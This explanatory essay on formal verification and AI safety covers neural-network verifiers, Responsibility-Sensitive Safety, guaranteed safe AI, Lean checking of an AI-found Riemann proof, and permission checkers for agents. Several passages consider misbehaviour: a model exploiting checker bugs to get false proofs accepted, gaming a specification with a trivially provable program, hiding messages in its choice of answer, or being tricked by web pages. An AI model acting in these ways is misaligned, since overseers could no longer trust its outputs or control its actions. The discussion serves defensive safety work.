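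Newer models seem to be much better at this. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed code for about 95% of the statements without the agent's tools. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 of their translations, but other AI models reviewed those 54 more closely and found only four real errors. Nobody reviewed the translations it accepted, so the full error rate is unknown. Of the 227 textbook statements, 18 were false as written or had lost necessary context, and a faithful translation of a false statement is also false.

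Software can catch some bad specifications by looking for counterexamples, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) discusses several existing tools that do this. Trying the empty set would expose the missing condition in the theorem about maxima. But the version with the swapped phrases has no counterexample, because it is true. Similarly, if engineers mistakenly write "brake whenever the distance to a pedestrian is below zero", every car satisfies the rule, because distance is never negative.

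Experts agree on what the textbook theorem is supposed to mean, but there is no such agreement about "drive considerately" or "don't give harmful advice", so better translation will help less with those instructions.

### Trust without a complete specification

People routinely work under ambiguity, and others still trust them. A human assistant told "Cancel my meetings with Sam on Friday" has no formal specification. Good assistants ask when a mistake would have serious consequences, follow convention otherwise, and are accountable for their mistakes. Hogan writes that before he moved to California, he had never heard of a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic. When he first encountered one, he slowed down and stayed behind the police, whereas a Waymo car in the same situation tried to get past.

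OpenAI has taken a similar view of its own models. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company reorganised its description of how they should behave around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. It treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, and expects models to use judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. This may well produce better behaviour than a longer list of rules, but "use good judgement" is not a property we can substitute for P, so evidence about it has to come from observing what the models do.

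The comparison with people shows that trust doesn't require a complete specification. AI systems haven't necessarily earned that trust, though, because the habits that justify it in people are less dependable in machines. Whether an agent asks for clarification can depend on the program around the model. Ji and colleagues found that one OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own coding tool and in 10.5% inside another. Accountability also differs, because the threat of dismissal can't restrain a robotaxi, so its operator has to answer for it. A single misreading of hand signals can affect thousands of cars at once, but the operator can also correct them all with one update, which nobody can do for human drivers.

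### Requirements that hold under every reading

Nobody can prove that an assistant always does what its user means, because no fixed specification captures that for every request. Engineers can still prove narrower requirements that don't depend on how the assistant interprets the request. For example, a small separate program could control access to the calendar and cancel a meeting only after the user has seen its exact title and time and pressed "confirm". A proof that the program does this would hold even if the assistant misunderstood which person or day the user meant. How much this protects users in practice depends on whether they read what they confirm. According to Ji and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that users of its coding tool approve 93% of permission requests.

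For a robotaxi, the requirement might be that once the detection software reports a stop signal from an officer, the commanded speed stays at zero until one of a fixed list of release conditions occurs. This is precise enough that engineers could prove the control software meets it, and it would keep the car stopped even if a van blocked its view of the officer. The proof would not show that the list is correct. If the list omits a condition it needs, the car may block a junction after the officer has left. If it includes one it shouldn't, the car may set off while the officer still wants it to wait.

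## Formal proofs about neural networks and driving rules

Nobody can check a neural network by reading it line by line, as an engineer can with the release conditions for a stopped robotaxi, because a network consists of thousands or billions of numbers that mean little on their own. But a trained network is also a fixed formula, so people can prove things about it. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, since each proof concerns one network and not all possible programs. Engineers can now prove simple properties of networks much smaller than a chatbot, and can prove that certain driving rules prevent certain collisions. Every such proof starts from a mathematical description of the inputs or the road, and critics mostly doubt that the description will fit the world.

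### Pushing an interval through a network

Most of the networks that researchers try to verify use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Take a tiny network with one input, two ReLU neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose x is a sensor reading anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, and engineers want to prove that y never falls below 0.3. They can't test infinitely many readings, but they can work out bounds for each neuron in turn:

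1. 2x − 1 is between 0.8 and 1.2. This is always positive, so ReLU doesn't change it.
2. x − 0.5 is between 0.4 and 0.6, and ReLU doesn't change it either.
3. y is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and at most 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8.

This method is sound, meaning that it never proves anything false. No reading in the range can push y outside [0.2, 0.8]. But the method fails to prove that y is at least 0.3, although this is true. Both neurons stay positive over the whole range, so

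y = (2x − 1) − (x − 0.5) = x − 0.5

and the true range of y is [0.4, 0.6]. The bound of 0.2 combines the first neuron's value at x = 0.9 with the second neuron's value at x = 1.1, and x can't be both at once.

Cutting the input range in half helps. The lower half gives [0.3, 0.6] and the upper half gives [0.4, 0.7], so y is at least 0.3 everywhere and the proof succeeds. With n equal pieces the bounds become

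[0.4 − 0.2/n, 0.6 + 0.2/n]

which approach the true range as n grows. But a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each of their ranges in half would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

A verifier can avoid much of this work by recording how each neuron depends on x, instead of only its highest and lowest values. In the example it would record 2x − 1 and x − 0.5, subtract them, and get the exact answer at once. This is harder when a neuron's input z can be either negative or positive, because ReLU then has a bend in it. For z between −1 and 1, the verifier can trap the function between two straight lines:

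0 ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2

At z = 0 the upper line allows outputs up to 0.5, although the true value is 0. Errors like this can build up from layer to layer. If the final bounds are too loose, the verifier treats z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate cases, because ReLU is a straight line in each.

### Exact solvers and the aircraft networks

A verifier can get an exact answer by considering separately the cases where each ReLU is on, passing its input through, and off, giving zero. In each combination of cases, the network reduces to linear equations, and standard methods can determine whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output. The solver returns such an input as a counterexample if it finds one, and the property holds if no combination contains one.

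The number of combinations doubles with each neuron, so a network of 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the main limit on earlier solvers. Guy Katz and colleagues reduced the problem with the solver they presented in *Reluplex* (2017). As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver allows a neuron's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent and corrects the inconsistencies as it goes. It considers a neuron's two cases separately only when necessary, and often it isn't. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

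Its test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the situation of the aircraft, five outputs score the possible advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score wins. An engineer might require that the network never recommends "no turn" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. In mathematical terms, B is the set of inputs that describe such encounters, and the requirement is that

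for every x in B, some other advisory has a lower score than "no turn"

Researchers checked four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

ACAS Xu suits this kind of proof unusually well because its inputs are a few physical quantities, so an engineer can describe a dangerous encounter by giving a range for each. No comparable description exists for "a camera image that contains a pedestrian", because the pixels can take almost any values, depending on the pedestrian's clothes, the light and the background.

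### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers compare their tools every year at a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the latest round, in which eleven teams entered 13 tools. The organisers set 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. These included the aircraft problems, now with a limit of 116 seconds each.

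| Network | Parameters | Typical property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Certain encounters never lead to certain advisories |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes in the pixels don't change the label |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes in the pixels don't change the label |
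| Image generator with distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | The estimated distance to a vehicle stays close to the intended one |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them don't change the label |

Other properties concerned stability or monotonicity. A monotonicity property might require a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part to give a lower estimate when certain sensor readings get worse.

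The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics chips and combines linear bounds with case splitting. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 and isn't on the organisers' list of tools that gave incorrect results. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8, so AI can evidently help to write good verifiers.

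These totals are little guide to how verifiers would perform on a typical large network, because the organisers and teams chose problems that their tools had some chance of solving. Only 18 of the problems involved VGG16. The image generator is also large, but it has just five inputs, so a verifier has far fewer possibilities to consider than it would for a whole photograph.

Most of the image properties also cover only very small changes. In one set of problems, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree, which is less than a car's camera shakes on any road. Similarly, a proof about a photograph of a stop sign may cover every slight change in the brightness of each pixel but not the same sign behind a branch.

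Proofs can cover larger changes, but the networks are then less accurate. Kaulen trained networks specifically to be provable and tested them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. When the proof had to cover brightness changes of up to 2/255 of the full scale, one network labelled 83.5% of unaltered images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier could prove that the label was right and that no such change would alter it. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57.2% of unaltered images correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35.5%. Even 8/255 is only about 3% of the brightness scale, and passing clouds can change a street scene by much more.

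Verifiers can also make mistakes. The competition's organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. Another tool, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds because it found no violation among the points it sampled. Its developer calls such results high-confidence but unsound. In the long run, the organisers want every tool to produce a proof that separate software can check.

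Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers treat computer arithmetic as exact. Their proofs can be wrong for outputs extremely close to the limit. At least one tool, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Why "harmless" and "true" don't fit

These tools can check a property only if it specifies a set of numerical inputs and a condition on the output numbers. "The answer is true" doesn't supply such a condition. Suppose a chatbot correctly replies "The bridge is open" on Monday, then gives the same reply on Tuesday, after the bridge has closed. The network performed the same calculation and produced the same output both times, so no test of the output numbers alone can distinguish the true reply from the false one.

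Developers could require replies to match a database instead of requiring them to be true, or train a second network to score how harmful a reply is. A proof might then show that the chatbot's replies always match the database or always score below some limit. But if nobody had updated the database since the bridge closed, a reply saying the bridge was open would still match it, and a harmful reply would score below the limit if the second network scored it wrongly.

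Describing the inputs is just as hard. Casadio, Komendantskaya and two colleagues contributed a set of problems to the competition that tackles this for small text filters. One filter recognises questions that ask whether the user is talking to a machine, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps:

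1. Write many rewordings of a question that keep its meaning.
2. Use a language model to turn each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, which is a point in a 30-dimensional space.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all these points.
4. Prove that a small network gives every point in the box the right label.

The proof covers infinitely many points, but a new rewording may fall outside the box. The box may also contain sentences with a different meaning, and the label is wrong for those. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the points, although a mistake there would make the filter fail.

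Size is a further obstacle. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Such a model is more than ten times the size of VGG16. In 2026, the NeuralSAT team published a method aimed at large GPT models, but the competition included no general language model.

### A safe distance between two cars

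Some of what matters on the road can be expressed in numbers. A car can measure its speed and the gap ahead, and physics determines how far it travels while braking. Engineers can also verify a network together with the motion it controls. For example, CORA, another competition tool, can check whether a network keeps a car at a safe distance over a fixed period.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) apply the same physics to driving rules instead of networks. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

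For the first rule, they calculate the smallest gap from which a car can always avoid hitting the one ahead. The worst case is that the lead car brakes hard, and the car behind speeds up until it responds and then brakes only gently. The safe distance is

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car, u is the speed of the lead car, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b, while the lead car brakes by at most B. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the lead car's braking distance.

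Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375

so the car needs a gap of about 40.4 metres.

The proof that this works uses induction over time. While the gap is larger than d, the cars can't touch. If the gap shrinks to d, the car must respond within time ρ and brake by at least b, and the formula leaves it just enough room to stop. It keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small, so the proof covers the whole journey.

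The car can apply the rule to each surrounding vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up for a vehicle approaching from behind. If it did, the limits could conflict, like the two distance-keeping controllers described earlier.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) puts the model into KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. The paper proves that cars following the rules for speed and distance along a lane don't collide, and it translates the model into code in a way that preserves the proof. It also compares the code's behaviour in simulation with the model, so engineers can find where the two differ.

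### When the assumptions fail

The following table shows how large a gap the car in the example would have needed if one of the assumptions had failed.

| What happens | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 40.4 m |
| The lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m |
| The lead car is moving at 15 m/s, but the sensors report 20 | 51.3 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond instead of 0.5 | 56.5 m |
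| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² because the road is wet | 58.8 m |
| The lead car stops instantly, for example by hitting a wall | 65.4 m |

In the other five cases, the proof no longer rules out a collision for a car that follows at 40.4 metres, but the car won't necessarily crash. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates until it responds, and most cars wouldn't. If it holds its speed while the lead car brakes at 10 m/s², for instance, it stops with about 40 centimetres to spare.

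Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject assuming the worst and always leaving 65.4 metres, because such cautious cars would disrupt the flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the limits, with different values for wet or icy roads, so that everyone knows what a driver may expect of others. The limits therefore depend on a decision about acceptable risk as well as on how brakes perform.

Perception errors can defeat the rule. If the car doesn't detect the vehicle ahead, it has no gap to measure and never starts the required braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address this with redundancy and testing rather than a proof that the sensors work. They propose at least two independent sensing systems for every object, and calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate them for a target of one fatality per billion hours.

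The benefit of using two systems depends heavily on their failures being independent. If each system misses something dangerous about once in 32,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Each system's failures should show up a few times in 100,000 hours of data. But suppose fog causes one in a thousand of the first system's failures and always blinds the second system too. They will then fail together about once in 32 million hours, roughly thirty times too often.

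Other drivers can also cause accidents that no rule for one car can prevent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car boxed in on a busy highway, where nothing it does can stop a neighbouring car from swerving into it. They say the only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the car park. RSS therefore guarantees only that a car won't cause an accident under RSS's assumptions, though it could still be involved in one. If every road user followed the rules and kept to the assumptions, there would be no accidents.

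The formula assumes a known list of vehicles. In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry point out that engineers modelling a car's environment may not know how many other agents it contains or what kinds they are, let alone how each will behave. They add that perception tasks can be hard or impossible to specify formally. Choosing a cautious value for a lead car's braking doesn't help with a road user that the model leaves out, such as the OneWheel rider from Dietterich's example.

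### Guaranteed safe AI

The paper on guaranteed safe AI that earlier sections have drawn on proposes arguments like the one for following distance, but for powerful AI in general. Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system and its surroundings affect each other
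- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a proof or comparable assurance that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. RSS fits this pattern on a small scale. Its world model is a set of equations of motion with limits on how cars brake and accelerate, its specification forbids causing a collision, and its verifier can be a theorem prover.

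A world model has to include every possibility that matters for the specification, but it doesn't have to be complete or exact, and it may include possibilities that never occur. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation. For example, assuming that a lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² covers every stop from gentle to sudden without predicting which will happen.

This allows people to prove useful things about situations they can't predict, but it makes the system more cautious, because the verifier can approve fewer actions when the model includes more possibilities. If the model included everything pedestrians could physically do, the verifier would never approve driving down a busy street. It would approve normal driving if the model assumed that pedestrians always obey the signals, but a pedestrian would violate that assumption within minutes.

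Sometimes the world model is a neural network. In one of the competition's problem sets, a generator network produces camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier can then prove that the estimate is accurate for a whole range of distances and conditions, but only for images that the generator can produce. If the generator can't produce images of a truck carrying a mirror, the proof doesn't cover how the estimator handles one.

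### Objections and replies

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, replies to its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The two most substantive critiques she knew of were an essay by Andrew Dickson and the talk by Hatfield-Dodds.

Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that nobody can model the world well enough for the proofs to carry over to it. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that even with a proof relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model is accurate. He would rather researchers study the possible threats directly.

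Ammann accepts that no model is perfect, but argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one states them openly so that other people can inspect and correct them. This helps with an assumption like the 8 m/s² limit, which any brake engineer could question. It helps much less with something the modelers never considered, because reviewers have no line in the model to question.

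The sharpest dispute is about biology. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines for making DNA should work only with a proof of safety. Dickson replied that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating the entire human body. Hatfield-Dodds noted that scientists don't even know what much of the RNA in people does, and said the proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

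Ammann thinks a much smaller model would be enough. To show that a virus can't infect people, scientists would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair could let the virus in. Ammann admits that this isn't yet possible and that the check would also block some useful gene therapies. It would miss dangers such as a bacterium that releases a poison without entering any cell.

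Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper on guaranteed safe AI, says in a comment on Ammann's post that a board of experts would approve a list of sequences, so the machine wouldn't need to judge safety. The proof would show only that the machine can't make sequences that aren't on the list. Engineers know how to prove this kind of property, at least for the software. The board would decide which sequences are safe, much as regulators choose the braking limits in RSS.

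The two sides agree more about language models than you would expect from their titles. Ammann largely accepts that nobody can reason formally about a large model's weights, and Omohundro says the same about verifying transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. Both instead want proofs about the effects a network's outputs would have in a model of the world. Ammann also thinks guaranteed safe AI is a poor way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify. She considers it better suited to electrical grids, supply chains and research processes, where people have a solid scientific understanding of what can happen.

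In a comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates describe closed, well-understood settings when they argue that the approach is feasible, but point to the dangers of general AI when they argue that it's important. Another commenter asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, since Ammann hopes to contain systems that might manipulate people. Her post suggests making the AI prove that its answer is the only correct one, so that it has no freedom to hide a message in its choice of answer. But most useful requests, such as "write a polite reply to this customer", have more than one correct answer.

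Omohundro's main argument is that a complex system without a proof of safety probably has flaws, and that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit all of them. Suppose a program misbehaves on one input in a trillion. A million random tests would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the fault, and ordinary users might never trigger it, but an attacker who can analyse the program may find that input directly.

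This is a strong reason to want a proof wherever one is possible, but it doesn't make proofs easier to find. Adversaries can also attack a proof's assumptions. Someone who can't break a car's verified braking software might shine a laser into its camera, and the software would then respond correctly to false data. Omohundro accepts this point for hardware, and says that protection against physical attack needs its own model of the device and of what an attacker can do to it.

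Dickson also raises the practical problem of how people would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. A passenger can't tell whether a robotaxi runs the software its maker verified. Ammann proposes using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, although she adds that people would still need to trust the hardware.

### From physical systems to software

Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a working demonstration. Someone replied that the paper was less than a year old and that several funded projects would test the idea. The most prominent was Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple founded at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme set out in early 2024 to show that frontier AI could have real economic impact in business and in safety-critical fields.

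The programme has since narrowed. It had planned to fund a team to develop a general-purpose method, using machine learning, for putting AI under such guarantees. ARIA (2025) says its staff dropped the plan shortly before applications closed because they expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the abilities they needed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists that part of the programme as cancelled. Ammann has taken over as director, and ARIA says the programme now focuses on mathematical tools for assurance, which it plans to demonstrate in cybersecurity.

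Some of the AI progress this approach depends on has already happened. AI systems now write long mathematical proofs that a computer can check, which makes the verifier easier to build. There is much less evidence that AI can produce world models that people have good reason to believe, and a proof assistant can't check whether a model matches a real street.

Software is a sensible place to start because its world model is unusually good. A programming language defines what each instruction does, so the model can match the code almost exactly. Ammann's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers formally proved in full before AI could help much. The proof took a lot of skilled labour, and proofs that needed less could make many other programs more secure. They would also make it harder for an attacker to take control of a robotaxi.

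## Checking each answer or action instead of the whole model

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will always be right, but people can often prove that one of its answers is right. Suppose a chatbot gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051. Anyone can multiply them and get 8,051, so the answer is correct even if the chatbot guessed. This check is easy even for very large numbers, whose factors can be extremely hard to find.

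The same division of labour works wherever a model can supply evidence along with its answer. The model proposes something, and a small program, the checker, accepts or rejects it. The checker has to be sound:

for every claim s and all evidence e, if the checker accepts e as evidence for s, then s is true

This condition doesn't depend on the model, so a checker that meets it will work with any model, including future ones. The condition doesn't guarantee that the model will find an answer, and the checker will reject everything a bad model produces. Such a system is compatible with Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem because it can fail to answer questions that people can solve.

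### Seventeen million lines of proof

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers closely tied to the distribution of the primes. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

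Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 files of Lean, about 17 million lines, without a conventional paper. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. Yet the proof's correctness was settled in a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof on November 21. By then, dozens of people had compiled the files, and several checking programs had accepted the result.

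Their certificate follows four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret claims about Lean proofs. The first two are whether the formal statement matches the theorem people care about and whether the code compiles. The community also confirmed the other two, that the code proves that exact statement and that the proof is valid. A reader who accepts the certificate still has to trust the statement, the axioms and the checkers.

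### The statement

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes up only a couple of lines of Lean. In ordinary notation it is

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2

where ζ is the zeta function and Re(s) is the real part of s. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no proper value at 1. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before anyone had a proof, so there was no proof for them to fit it to. The statement relies on Mathlib's definitions of the zeta function and the complex numbers, which experts have vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's files prove exactly Mathlib's version.

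Other theorems are much harder to check in this way. Xena's example is the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently proved in Lean. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Xena also looked at 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

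### The axioms

A proof may use axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Someone could cheat by adding the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "proving" it in one line, so testers have Lean list every axiom a theorem depends on. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these are that two statements are equal if each implies the other, that objects become equal when a definition groups them together, and that one can choose a member from any nonempty collection.

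Mathematicians more often work in set theory than in Lean's logic, which is a form of type theory. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that researchers have shown how to translate between the two if they add some assumptions about very large infinite sets. Anyone who doubts the axioms behind this proof would therefore have to doubt much other mathematics too.

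### The checker

Lean's core checker is called the kernel. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Only a bug in the kernel could let a false theorem through.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, the kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the kernel bug was reported. Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel within an hour of the report.

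A second, independent checker helps, though it is far from a guarantee. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concluded that such checkers add little. He knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that got past a kernel, and compared them to a spare car that breaks down along with the first. But two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them.

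Even a rare fault matters when a model can keep trying. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in a million, a model that submits a million independent bad proofs has about a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. A model trained to get proofs accepted might also learn to look for the fault. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but this worry was one reason he set out to build a checker with its own proof of soundness.

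The result was con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved sound under Breitner's close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026), users still have to trust the set theory behind the soundness proof, as well as the compiler and other software that turn con-leche into a running program. To reduce the risk from that software, Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same method. The verification is circular because Lean's ordinary kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof, but this could hide a mistake only if the kernel had a bug that happened to affect that particular proof.

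Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in the exported Riemann proof in just over three minutes, using 64 processor threads. Sutherland reports that an older version stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition in it. Nanoda and other checkers also accepted the proof. The result could now be wrong only if the same files triggered several different faults.

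### What no longer matters

Nobody needs to know how Claude found the proof, because the theorem would still be true even if Claude had taken wrong turns for weeks, copied an idea without crediting it or tried to deceive its users. The training data and the random choice of words don't matter either. For this one output, the only obstacle left from earlier sections is the problem of stating what people mean.

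The model's intentions can still matter for the security of the computer that does the checking. Proof files can contain programs, and Xena points out that code written by AI could in theory delete a user's files. The community therefore checked an exported copy of the Riemann proof that contained no code to run. Lean's reference manual likewise recommends stronger precautions when a proof may be deliberately misleading than when its author may only have made honest mistakes.

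People can also know that the theorem is true before they understand why. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a 265-page draft explanation, which still depends on thirteen steps that it doesn't fully prove. Mathematicians need something like this draft to learn from the proof, but the Lean check doesn't show that the prose is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof behind another famous AI result does not correspond to the written one.

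The community's certificate covers only Claude's answer about the Riemann hypothesis. Claude could still get the next question wrong, so the user would need to check that answer separately.

### Programs that come with a proof

Software developers can use the same method. They write a specification, a model writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, and Lean checks the proof. Proving programs correct used to take too much labour for most software, as seL4 shows. Mathematical proofs used to take a lot of labour to formalise too. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

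Language models have also done well at verifying software. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave language models 423 specifications and asked for programs with proofs in Lean. GPT-5.4, which is no longer a leading model, solved 95.0% of them with up to 50 attempts or other steps per task. Yao concludes that the field needs harder tests based on modern code. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, outperformed systems built specially for writing proofs about software.

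There are also examples outside benchmarks, such as Con-leche. The talk *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes another, in which a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used file-compression program, in Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input.

These proofs are only as useful as their specifications. An obvious requirement for a compression program is that nobody loses any data:

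for every file x, decompress(compress(x)) = x

A program that leaves every file unchanged meets this requirement but saves no space. A developer who wanted smaller files would have to specify how much smaller, for which files and how quickly. A model that has to produce an accepted proof may well find the useless program first, since it is the easiest to prove correct.

### Checking what an agent may do

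An AI agent that manages a company's computers takes actions, and most of them don't come with a theorem. But a checker can still decide whether the agent has permission. Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing such permissions. A request names who wants to do what to which object, and Cedar compares it with the company's policies:

allow the request ⟺ at least one "permit" policy matches it, and no "forbid" policy does

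According to Lean's website, Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved security properties of that model. They then tested the code that customers use by comparing its behaviour with the model's. The proof covers only the model, so confidence in the code also depends on these tests.

Since the 1970s, security engineers have required any checkpoint like this to be impossible to bypass, tamper-proof, and small enough to verify. An agent that holds the administrator's password could bypass Cedar even if Cedar itself is sound. If the operator meets these conditions, the permissions hold even when a web page has tricked the agent, as Shkolnikov's monitor does.

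Security specialists want more checks of this kind. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field needs most. Permission systems for AI agents ranked third, and formal verification of security properties ranked ninth. One author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

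A permitted action can still be harmful. Suppose a company lets an agent delete backups that are more than 30 days old. A disk fault has corrupted every backup from the past 30 days without anyone noticing, and the only good copy is 31 days old. The agent requests to delete that copy, Cedar correctly allows it under this rule, and the company loses its last usable backup. The company could have required a tested newer copy before any deletion, but only if someone had thought of this problem in advance.

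### A verified core inside a learned system

Robotaxi engineers can divide the work in a similar way. Neural networks turn camera images into a list of objects and distances, and another learned component proposes a path. A small verified controller then checks the proposal and brakes if it is unsafe, for example if it would have the car accelerate towards a pedestrian. Floridi recommends this kind of design, which deals well with bad plans.

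It doesn't deal as well with bad perception. Take a simple controller for a pedestrian who is standing still in the car's path. It orders full braking when

D ≤ v·ρ + v²/(2b)

This is the earlier safe-distance formula, simplified for an obstacle that doesn't move and a car that doesn't speed up. D is the reported distance, v the car's speed, ρ the delay before braking and b the braking rate. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. Engineers can prove that the controller always brakes in time if D is correct.

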